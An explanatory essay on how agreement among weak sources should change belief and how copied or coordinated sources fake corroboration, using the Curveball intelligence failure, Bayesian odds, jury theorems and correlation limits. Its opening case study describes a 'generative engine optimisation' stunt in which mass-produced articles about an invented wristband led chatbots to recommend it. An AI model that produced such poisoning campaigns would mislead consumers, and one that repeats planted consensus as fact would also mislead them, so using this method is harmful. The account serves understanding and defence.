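# Corroboration from many weak sources, and how to avoid being fooled by coordinated ones

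## What is corroboration, and how can it be faked?

Corroboration is the support a claim gains when several reports agree on it. Courts look for it in testimony, historians in documents and journalists in interviews. It matters most when every source is weak, meaning that each report alone should change a reader's belief only a little. One anonymous post about a warehouse fire is weak evidence, but ten posts by people who each saw the smoke are much stronger evidence. If one person wrote all ten, or if nine of the writers had only read the first post, the ten together are about as strong as one. A reader who sees only the posts often can't tell whether they are independent, and businesses have emerged that exploit this.

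### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights show on China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, covered firms that sell "generative engine optimisation", or GEO. These firms write and place web content so that chatbots will find it and repeat it in their answers. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* ("Have AI models been 'poisoned'?") reproduces the CCTV finance channel's account of its own investigation.

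An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on a shopping site and entered the features of an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. From that one description, Liqing wrote more than ten promotional articles, with user feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry. It posted two of them through self-publishing accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot relied on a single article published that morning. It praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and concluded that the device suited older users and health enthusiasts.

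The insider then had Liqing post eleven articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". This time the insider asked for a smart health wristband recommendation without naming a product, and two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. CCTV did not name the chatbots. According to Jungco (2026) in *China Probe*, ByteDance said that its Doubao chatbot was not affected, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's reasoning.

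The two tests exposed different weaknesses. In the first, nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so the chatbot had only one weak source and nothing to check it against. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* that niche topics are easy to manipulate because the AI has so little to work with. In the second, the wristband had to compete with real products, and the insider advised creating the appearance of corroboration by publishing many articles with varied angles, which the models could "cross-verify". A GEO salesman told CCTV much the same.

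It is harder to say how much the number of articles mattered, because the insider never asked the general question when only two were up. The research group China Media Project noted that the whole exercise was staged for CCTV's reporters, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often it does. Other reports suggest that it was not a fluke. The blogger aritang wrote that a video maker repeated it the next day with another fake product. The Star described a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package. AI-written articles posted through thousands of accounts brought the company to the top when users asked AI assistants for boiler brands. By August, Caixin Global was reporting that listed companies and their publicists met GEO vendors before earnings releases to shape chatbots' answers to investors. The man who runs Liqing told CCTV that websites charge only a few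 tens of yuan to publish an article.

### Curveball

False corroboration can also build up when nearly everyone who repeats a claim believes it. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on reports of mobile laboratories, but after the invasion investigators found no evidence that these laboratories had existed. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, reconstructed the error in 2005, and its *Case Study* on Iraq remains the official account.

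The story of the laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The German intelligence officers who debriefed him later told reporters that his information was often vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The Germans would not give the Americans direct access to him, but passed their notes to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials there regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. The analysts found his story detailed and technically plausible, and it fitted what they already believed.

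As the reports accumulated, the agencies stated the claim with more confidence. In December 2000 an intelligence paper attributed it to "a single source", with the caveat that the agencies could not confirm it. By September 2002 the director of the CIA was telling Senate committees "we know". The October estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", which were Curveball and three other people who had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another of the three took back his statement in October 2003.

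According to the commission, a German representative warned a CIA division chief in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other streams of reporting supported the same conclusion. He later said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". When there are many reports, people who each handle only some of them are tempted to assume that the others provide enough support.

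Even the checks on Curveball's story may have been circular. Analysts had matched some of his details against satellite images and published material. A sceptical CIA officer objected that the images showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have read the rest himself. If he had, the analysts were checking his story against its own sources. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew all his reports. It found no sign that any organisation had directed him, and guessed that he had wanted asylum. In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had invented the laboratories in the hope of toppling Saddam Hussein (Democracy Now!, *Key Bush Admin “Source” Admits to Lying about Iraqi WMD*, 2011).

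### Sources, reports and origins

A *source* is anyone or anything that publishes claims, such as a person, an account, a website, a news outlet or an AI model. A *report* is one statement of a claim by one source, so Curveball was one source with about a hundred reports. The *origin* is the observation, document or author from which one or more reports ultimately derive. The origin of the Apollo-9 reports was the description that the insider typed into Liqing.

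The common origin of several reports can be a document. The October 2002 estimate also mentioned that Niger planned to send uranium to Iraq, based mainly on three reports from a foreign intelligence service. The commission found that all three went back to forged documents. Comparing the reports with one another could not have revealed this, but the International Atomic Energy Agency recognized the forgeries as soon as it saw the documents. They had flawed letterheads and dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

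A *copy* is a report that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded, without new observation. The news coverage of the Apollo-9 is full of copies. A day after the finance channel's text, CCTV's news service published Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, with the same eleven articles and the same two-hour wait. It credits the finance channel, so the matching figures show only that somebody transcribed them correctly. Details can also change in copying. Jungco wrote that chatbots began recommending the device "within hours", which conflates the two-hour test with the three-day test, and China Media Project called the wristband a smartwatch.

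*Coordination* means that several sources assert a claim by common plan, whether or not they copy one another's words. A *sybil* is one of several false identities that a single party runs to be counted several times. The imaginary experts and the imaginary customer who reviewed the Apollo-9 were sybils, and the insider coordinated them. Curveball's case had many copies, but the commission found no common plan behind them.

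Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, explained in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that a single planted article may look like ordinary promotion. The coordination becomes clear only when someone compares a batch of articles and sees that they all support the same answer. Lian also warned of "synthetic consensus", in which later models draw on AI-written pages until a claim appears to have many sources, although all of them copy one origin.

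Both cases lacked *independence*. Two reports are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, reading one doesn't help you predict the other. Liqing's articles are not independent, because someone who knows that the Apollo-9 does not exist can still predict, after reading one article, that the next will praise the wristband. Likewise, someone who knows that Iraq had no mobile laboratories can still predict from Curveball's first ten reports that the eleventh will very likely describe some.

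Sources are therefore independent when their reports trace back to the facts by separate routes. Liqing's articles differed in wording, genre and supposed author, and the insider wanted them to differ because readers mistake variety for independence. The American papers on Iraq came from different offices, but neither kind of difference shows that the routes were separate. Even sources that have never met can fail to be independent. One of the three people who seemed to back up Curveball was another asylum seeker. If both men hoped that a dramatic story would help them stay abroad, that hope could have led them to tell similar stories without any contact.

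### Why separate agreement is evidence

Several reports may agree because the claim is true and each source found that out, because the reports have a common origin or plan, or because the sources separately made the same error. Independent sources have no common origin or plan, and they are usually unlikely to make the same error because there are many ways to be wrong. For example, two bystanders who misread a car's number plate will seldom misread it as the same wrong number. If two bystanders independently report the same number, they very probably read it correctly, even if neither has good eyesight.

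The discrediting of Curveball's story is an example of this. He claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed twelve workers. Members of his family told investigators that he was not in Iraq at the time, and travel records later supported their account. A relative may misremember and a border official may record the wrong date, but neither mistake makes the other more likely, and both would have had to place him abroad at the same time. Once the CIA had the travel records, in January 2004, most of its analysts accepted that he had made the story up. The people he had named as colleagues also denied any knowledge of the project, but their agreement deserves less weight because anyone accused of building weapons for a fallen regime has a reason to deny it.

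How much support each further report adds depends on how often such a source is wrong and how many wrong answers it could have given. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so independent errors coincide fairly easily. They rarely coincide on a detailed claim, but agreement on the details doesn't show where that agreement came from. Eleven reviewers who all mention "quantum entanglement sensing" certainly didn't hit on the phrase by chance, and since no such wristband existed for them to test, they must have got it from the same place.

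### Two opposite mistakes

Readers can mistake copies for confirmations. The chatbots may have done so with the eleven articles, and the same mistake appears in the October 2002 estimate, with its "multiple sensitive sources". The commission also found it in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence digest the president gets each morning, where a "daily drumbeat" of items from a single source gave an impression of confirming evidence. Counting copies can still lead to a right answer. Chatbots now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as a hoax, which aritang attributes to coverage of the broadcast, now the dominant material on the subject. Most of that coverage derives from CCTV and is no more independent than the fake reviews were. The good reason to believe the product is a hoax is that CCTV's reporters watched the insider invent it.

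The analysts who trusted Curveball also made the opposite mistake of dismissing real agreement as a plot. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside, and some speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. United Nations inspectors had searched for years without finding any such laboratory, and a CIA memorandum cited this as a sign that they were "well hidden". The satellite images and the inspections were almost entirely independent, and both cast doubt on Curveball's account. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden large weapons programmes before 1991. But the commission found that the analysts appear never to have considered that the searches failed because there was nothing to find. They reasoned the same way when Iraq said that some aluminium tubes it had tried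 to buy were for rockets. Analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear programme, and the commission wrote that their theory about the tubes "almost could not be disproved".

A claim that several sources are coordinated needs its own evidence, such as a shared author, a paid placement or a document behind all the reports. Agreement cannot serve as that evidence, because sources also agree when a claim is true. People who dislike what the sources agree on can also use the accusation to dismiss it. China Media Project observed that Chinese officials had begun to fold "AI poisoning" into older warnings about hostile foreign forces, and that the real harm to consumers helps to legitimise controls that can overreach. A general rule of distrusting agreement could also be exploited, because anyone who wanted a true claim ignored could post many crude copies of it to make readers think it was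 part of a campaign.

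## How far should agreement among independent weak sources move a belief?

The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 to 1,000 mean a probability of about 0.1%. Each independent report multiplies these odds by some factor. A reader who can estimate that factor can work out how far ten or a hundred reports together should move the odds.

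### The odds formula

Let H be a claim and E a report of it. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the probability of H after the report is P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ P(E). Here P(E if H) is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true. In the same way, the probability that H is false is P(not H) × P(E if not H) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is usually hard to estimate, and leaves:

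new odds = old odds × [P(E if H) ÷ P(E if not H)]

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, L, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* (2000), Bovens and Hartmann call a source a "randomizer" if it is equally likely to assert a claim whether or not the claim is true. A randomizer has an L of 1, so its reports leave the claim's probability unchanged.

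Now suppose that k sources report the claim. If they are independent, then once the truth of the claim is fixed, the probability of getting all k reports is the product of their separate probabilities. This is so whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratios multiply:

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

If sources answer a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time, whichever answer is true, each affirms a true claim with probability 0.65 and a false one with probability 0.35, so L is 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. For a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, one report barely matters, but ten multiply the odds by 1.86^10, or about 490, which raises the claim's probability to about 33%. Two more reports would raise it to about 63%.

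Small differences in reliability greatly change the result. If the sources are right 55% of the time, L is only 1.22 and ten reports multiply the odds by about 7.4, so the same claim would still have a probability below 1%.

### Dissent and the jury theorem

A source of the same quality that denies the claim divides the odds by the same factor, so it cancels one that affirms it. If ten sources that are right 65% of the time affirm the claim and four deny it, the remaining six multiply the odds by 41, raising the claim's probability from 0.1% to about 4%. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot stated the rule for two opposed witnesses in his *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, translated 2013).

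So only the margin between the two sides matters. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally reliable, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. List also calculated the margin needed to make someone 99% sure of a claim they initially gave a one-in-a-thousand chance. The last column below gives his figures, except for the 65% row, which follows from the same formula.

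| How often each source is right | Factor per report | Probability after ten agreeing reports | Margin needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.15% | 288 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.7% | 58 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 5.5% | 29 |
| 65% | 1.86 | 33% | 19 |
| 75% | 3 | 98% | 11 |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.99% | 6 |

A confirmation and a denial cancel exactly only if the sources are equally good at recognising true and false claims. If a cautious inspector confirms 40% of real gas leaks but only 2% of imagined ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds of a leak by 20, while a denial multiplies them by 0.61. It therefore takes about six denials to undo one confirmation.

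List built on the work of the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how reliable a majority vote is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent and all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty. With eleven voters who are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the group needs about a hundred voters to do as well.

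The theorem gives the chance, before anyone votes, that a majority will be right. A reader who already has the votes wants to know how likely a particular claim is to be true, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Condorcet had a formula for this, but it works only for claims that start at even odds. Ten unopposed reports from sources that are right 65% of the time raise the probability of such a claim to 99.8%, but a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 reaches only 33%.

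### When there are many ways to be wrong

The examples so far have been yes-or-no questions. Agreement is worth more when the question is about a date, a price or the name of a culprit, because there are many possible wrong answers and independent sources rarely give the same one.

Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source is usually wrong. Suppose two sources are each right only 30% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Each gives any particular wrong answer 0.7% of the time, so the probability that both give the same wrong answer is 100 × 0.007 × 0.007, or 0.49%. They therefore agree 9.49% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time (9 / 9.49). If a third such source also agrees, the figure rises to 99.9%. These figures assume that no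 answer was more plausible than the others at the start.

Cournot made the same point about two people who each get one calculation in twenty wrong. The chance that both make a mistake is 1 in 400. But if their results match, the probability that the result is correct can be much higher than 399 in 400, because two careless people would rarely make the same mistake.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when independent sources tend to make the same mistake. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia will say Sydney, without copying anyone. Suppose the two sources are still right 30% of the time, but half of their errors fall on one popular mistake. They both make that mistake 12.25% of the time (0.35 × 0.35), and they agree on one of the other 99 errors only 0.12% of the time. Both are right 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 9 cases out of 21.37, or 42%. If ten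 such sources all agree, the chance that they are right falls to 18%, because each is more likely to make the popular mistake than to give the right answer.

Knowing which answer is the tempting one helps the reader interpret agreement. If the two sources agree on any other answer, they are right almost 99% of the time. If they agree on the tempting answer, and the reader doesn't know whether it is true, each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.35 and slightly lowers the odds. In practice, more than 30% of sources would probably give the tempting answer if it were true, so this calculation overstates the drop. But sources that are usually wrong can corroborate one another only if they give the true answer more often than any single wrong one.

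### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that unreliable witnesses can establish a story by agreeing on it, because false reports would probably differ. In a passage quoted in Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He compared agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row. But he required each report to have at least some credibility of its own.

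Under the usual definitions, agreement among independent witnesses gives their story no support if none of their reports has any credibility of its own. Each such report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones gives one. Michael Huemer argued this in 1997, and Olsson proved it more generally in 2002. Laurence BonJour was therefore wrong to claim in 1985 that if enough independent witnesses tell the same story, truth-telling becomes the only available explanation, even if none of them deserved any trust at the start.

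BonJour's view may seem plausible because "no credibility" can mean two things. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), imagines a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. A witness who is right half the time names Smith. The report has no credibility in the sense that it leaves Smith as likely to be innocent as guilty, but it still raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%. If errors fall evenly on the other nine suspects, a second independent accusation raises it to 90%. Roche thinks BonJour meant that a report with no credibility leaves its claim as likely to be false as true, in which case the proof doesn't apply to his view.

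Huemer later changed his mind and argued that the proof relies on bad definitions of both independence and lack of credibility. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, tests the result in a non-probabilistic model based on how well beliefs explain one another. These replies matter for theories of justification but make little difference to someone weighing testimony, because Lewis's condition is easy to meet. If there is even a small chance that a witness saw the culprit, and the witness otherwise guesses, they are more likely to name the right person than someone who only guesses.

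### How agreement raises trust in the witnesses

Readers usually have to guess how reliable their sources are, so each report is also evidence about its source. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and each witness is equally likely to be an observer who tells the truth or a guesser who affirms the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. When the first witness affirms the claim, its probability rises to 25%, but the probability that this witness is an observer falls from 50% to 17%, because a guesser is more likely than an observer to affirm an unlikely claim. A second witness who agrees raises the probability of the claim to 50% and the probability that the first witness is an observer to 33%. A third raises them to 75% and 50%.

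*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) gives a similar example of witnesses reporting the colour of a ball. A second witness who agrees with the first raises the probability that the first told the truth from 85% to 95%. The reader can apply this extra trust to the first witness's other claims, but shouldn't count it as a further reason to believe the same claim. In the example of observers and guessers, each report multiplies the odds by three, and that figure already allows for the chance that the witness is guessing.

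An odd story can gain more credibility from agreement than a plausible one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes an eyewitness whose testimony would clear a defendant but is so unusual that it sounds made up. If a second independent eyewitness tells a similar story, both become more credible, because two liars would be unlikely to invent similar stories. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Testimony* (2003), call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

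Suppose that each witness is again equally likely to be an observer or a guesser, and that guessers name a suspect at random. If one witness names Smith, he is 75% likely to be guilty when there are two suspects, but only about 50% likely when there are a hundred. If two witnesses name him, the order reverses, and he is 90% likely to be guilty with two suspects and 99% likely with a hundred. With a hundred suspects, Smith was less likely to be guilty before anyone testified, but two guessers are also far less likely to pick the same name.

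This works only if false witnesses have many stories to choose from. If everyone has heard the same rumour, liars can easily tell the same odd story, and its oddness counts against it as usual. Philosophers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Olsson criticised L. Jonathan Cohen's earlier account of it, and later rejected a defence of Cohen by Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues.

No measure of how well a set of reports fits together can show, in general, which sets are more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann in 2003 and Olsson in 2005 proved that this holds even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of claims, one of which is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly reliable, and the other if they are not. Whichever set a measure ranks higher, the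 ranking is therefore wrong at some level of reliability.

The same thing can happen with the suspects. If each witness has a 50% chance of being an observer, two matching accusations make Smith's guilt 93% likely with ten suspects and 90% likely with two. If each has only a 10% chance, the figures are 33% with ten suspects and 60% with two. A good fit between reports is still a useful sign. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all established measures of fit gave the higher score to the more probable set of reports in most cases. But a reader who knows nothing about the witnesses' reliability can't tell from the fit alone how much to believe them.

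### Mutawatir reports

Muslim scholars developed a test for agreement while studying hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Each hadith comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on, and scholars judged most reports by the character and memory of those people. They called a report *mutawatir* if they thought too many people had transmitted it for them to have colluded in inventing it. They regarded such a report as certain and other reports as only probable. The idea came from Greek empiricism, and Muslim rationalists were using the term by the ninth century.

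The usual conditions required many transmitters in every generation, because a story that thousands of people repeat may still go back to one person. The first transmitters also had to have seen or heard what they reported, not inferred it. This helps to exclude popular mistakes. A whole city may share a false theory without any plot, but its people are much less likely to imagine the same public event separately. Scholars proposed minimum numbers of transmitters from a handful to more than three hundred and never agreed on one.

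In the odds formula, the doctrine sets the probability of so many reports of a falsehood at zero, but multiplying likelihood ratios can only make it tiny, never zero. A count alone can't rule out collusion, which also depends on who the transmitters were and whether they could have met. The count relies on the lists of transmitters, and modern historians have found that forgers could invent those too. Cournot refused to apply his formula to facts known through tradition. He thought such calculations assumed a "fictitious independence" between facts that were really connected.

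### Reliability, silence and independence

The odds formula requires an estimate of how reliable the sources are, and small errors in that estimate compound with each report. If sources that seem to be right 65% of the time are really right 45% of the time, ten agreeing reports divide the odds by 7.4, when the reader thinks they multiply them by 490. Uncertainty about reliability should also make the reader more cautious than the average reliability would suggest. Suppose it is equally likely that all ten sources are right 65% of the time or that all ten are right 55% of the time. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 43, because if the claim is false, the less reliable sources are over ten times more likely to all agree on it.

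Cournot warned that even honest witnesses err more when a story is marvellous or suits their party. A source's other reports sometimes make it possible to estimate its reliability, and how the sources' votes split also gives some information about it. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start by treating every level of competence between 50% and 100% as equally likely, then update that estimate using the jury's vote. A vote of 10 to 0 makes the verdict 99.95% likely to be correct, while a vote of 56 to 44 makes it only 88% likely, although its margin is larger. A close vote suggests that the question is hard. Romeijn and Atkinson add that a unanimous vote in a small jury may result from groupthink.

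The reader also needs to know how many sources could have reported the claim but didn't. Suppose a thousand people live within sight of a warehouse. If it is on fire, each has a 2% chance of posting about it, and if it isn't, each has a 1% chance of posting that it is, by mistake or as a prank. Ten posts appear. Each is twice as likely if the fire is real, so someone who counts only the posts will multiply the odds of a fire by 1,024. But 990 people posted nothing, and each silence is slightly more likely if there is no fire. Together the silences divide the odds by about 23,000, so the net effect of all the evidence is to divide the odds by about 23. The evidence points away from a fire because a real one would have produced about twenty posts, and ten is the number to expect without one.

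Silence means little if the silent people had no way of knowing about the fire, or if they rarely post about anything. Silence is also hard to measure on the web, because a search for a claim mostly finds pages that mention it, and people who looked into the claim and found nothing often don't report that.

The reader may multiply the likelihood ratios only if the sources are independent. Reports that may share an origin need a discount, even if the sources have had no contact with each other. Cournot noted that if both of his calculators use the same faulty table, the chance that they make the same error can be higher than 1 in 400. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about juries. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to one another still hear the same evidence. If an honest-seeming witness lies to them all, most of them may be wrong, and then a larger jury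 is even more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

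## How much is agreement worth when the sources may share an origin?

How much to discount reports that may share an origin depends on how their sources are connected. The sources may have overlapping information, they may all have read the same document, or a single party may have written all the reports.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose k people estimate the same quantity, such as next year's inflation, and a reader averages their answers. The correlation between two people's errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both people always make the same error. Answers can agree even when their errors are unrelated, as when two good thermometers measure the same air.

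Let every error have variance v, and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors then has k terms of size v, one for each person, and k(k−1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

v × [1 + (k−1)ρ] ÷ k

The average of n independent estimates would have an error variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information:

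effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k−1)ρ]

As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never passes it. At ρ = 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 5 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
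| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived these limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and found the upper bounds "remarkably low".

Real experts can be close to the bottom of the table. Diebold, Mora and Shin's *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025) examines forecasts that American economists submitted to a quarterly survey between 1968 and 2023, and estimates the correlation between their errors at 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, an unlimited number of such economists is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth, or 1.5 to 1.7 of inflation. Their errors can be this correlated without any copying, because the economists largely rely on the same information. At the shortest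 horizon, averaging five growth forecasts lowered the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen lowered it by 18%.

The economists' errors were not all equally correlated, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the average result over all groups of k forecasters if ρ is the average covariance of their errors divided by the average variance. A particular group can do much better or worse. Language models seem to have similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

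### Copies, repeated readings and separate origins

The ceiling is easiest to understand when all the reports go back to one piece of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) models this case by splitting each report's error into a part that comes from the evidence and a part added by the person reporting it.

Suppose that a gauge measures the height of a river with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and that someone posts a blurred photograph of it. Everyone who reads the photograph adds an error of their own, typically 15 centimetres. Variances of unrelated errors add up, so a single reading has an error variance of 100 + 225, or 325, which means a typical error of 18 centimetres. Averaging m readings shrinks only the part that the readers added:

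error variance = 100 + 225 ÷ m

However many people read the photograph, their average can't be more accurate than the gauge. The correlation between two readings, ρ, is the gauge's share of the variance, 100 ÷ 325, or about 0.31. The average is therefore worth at most 1/ρ, or 3.25, independent readings.

The table compares this with two other ways of getting many reports. In one, people repeat the first person's reading without looking at the photograph. In the other, each person reads a different gauge, and the gauges err independently.

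| Number of reports | Copies of one reading | Separate readings of one gauge | Readings of separate gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 cm | 18 cm | 18 cm |
| 2 | 18 cm | 14.6 cm | 12.7 cm |
| 10 | 18 cm | 11.1 cm | 5.7 cm |
| 100 | 18 cm | 10.1 cm | 1.8 cm |

Exact copies add no information. Bara calls any report that adds nothing to those already in hand an "epistemic Sybil", even if an honest person wrote it. But a shared origin does not by itself make a report worthless, and a reader who counted all the readings of the photograph as one would lose information. Still, a theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that reports made only from one piece of evidence, taken together, never contain more information about the question than that evidence does.

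The ceiling is lower still if readers tend to misread the photograph in the same way, perhaps because glare makes a 3 look like an 8. If half the variance the readers add is common to all of them, the typical error can't fall below 14.6 centimetres, and any number of readings is worth at most 1.5 independent ones. Bara expects this problem when several AI agents run on the same underlying model.

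The hundred or so American reports on Curveball all came from one source. They could make it clearer what he had claimed, but what they could show about Iraq was limited by how honest he was.

The formula for the effective number is exact only for estimates with normally distributed errors. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the value of yes-or-no reports with a separate model, in which an origin holds a yes or a no that may be wrong, and each person who reports it sometimes flips the answer by mistake. When each report is right 65% of the time and the correlation between two people's mistakes is 0.3, three matching reports are worth 1.7 independent ones, whereas the formula gives 1.9.

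The difference grows with the number of reports. At these settings the origin is right about 75% of the time. Ten matching reports leave almost no doubt about what the origin said, but they can't make the origin more reliable, so they multiply the odds by only 3. They are worth about 1.8 independent reports, less than the 2.7 the formula gives.

### Jurors who see the same evidence

Condorcet's independence assumption fails if the jurors all rely on the same evidence, as they do in most trials. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces this assumption with a chain in which the truth influences the evidence, and only the evidence influences the votes.

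In their model, the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but still correlated if you fix only the truth. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit. You would guess that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

Dietrich and List call evidence misleading if even an ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it, as in their example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. If each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as the ideal observer would, the majority becomes almost certain to do so as the jury grows. The probability that the verdict is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

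Suppose that the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, whether or not the defendant is guilty, that guilt starts at even odds, and that each juror matches the ideal observer 65% of the time. One vote to convict raises the probability of guilt to 62%, five unanimous votes raise it to 87%, and ten raise it to just under 90%. More votes can never raise it above 90%, so if a court requires 95%, a unanimous jury could not justify a conviction, however large it was.

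Other researchers had already studied juries with opinion leaders or dominant schools of thought. In those models, the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the jury grows, only more slowly, as long as the votes are not too strongly correlated. When jurors share a body of evidence, that chance levels off below certainty. Ten people who saw a warehouse burning from ten different windows are like Condorcet's jurors, but ten people who watched the same video could all be wrong because it shows a different fire.

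### A small chance that one party wrote everything

In these models, extra reports add little to the case but never weaken it, whereas they can weaken it if one party may have written all of them.

Suppose there is a probability c that a single party controls all k sources and would affirm the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, and each is right with probability p. The reader sees all k sources, and all of them affirm the claim. If the claim is true, the probability of this is c + (1−c)pᵏ, because either the party is at work or k independent sources all got it right. If the claim is false, the independent sources must all have got it wrong, so the probability is c + (1−c)(1−p)ᵏ. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

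[c + (1−c)pᵏ] ÷ [c + (1−c)(1−p)ᵏ]

The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator is at least c, so the ratio can't exceed 1/c. If there is a 1% chance of such a party, no number of reports can multiply the odds by more than 100, even if the sources would otherwise be highly reliable.

With weak sources, the ratio stays far below that cap. The following figures are for sources that are right 65% of the time, with c at 1%. The last column assumes the claim started at even odds.

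| Affirming reports, with no dissent | Factor if the sources are surely independent | Factor with a 1% chance of one author | Probability that one party wrote them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6% |
| 5 | 22 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 490 | 2.3 | 60% |
| 20 | 240,000 | 1.02 | 99% |

When sources may share an origin, five unanimous reports are much stronger evidence than ten, and twenty are almost worthless. Independent sources that are each right only 65% of the time should often disagree. Twenty of them would all affirm a true claim about once in 5,500 times, whereas a party that controlled all twenty would have them affirm it every time. Twenty unanimous reports therefore point to a single author, who would have affirmed the claim whether or not it was true, so they are almost no evidence for it.

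Some dissent makes the majority more convincing, because the single party in this model never contradicts itself, so a split vote rules out a single party behind all the sources. If the twenty sources split thirteen to seven, as independent sources typically would on a true claim, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 41.

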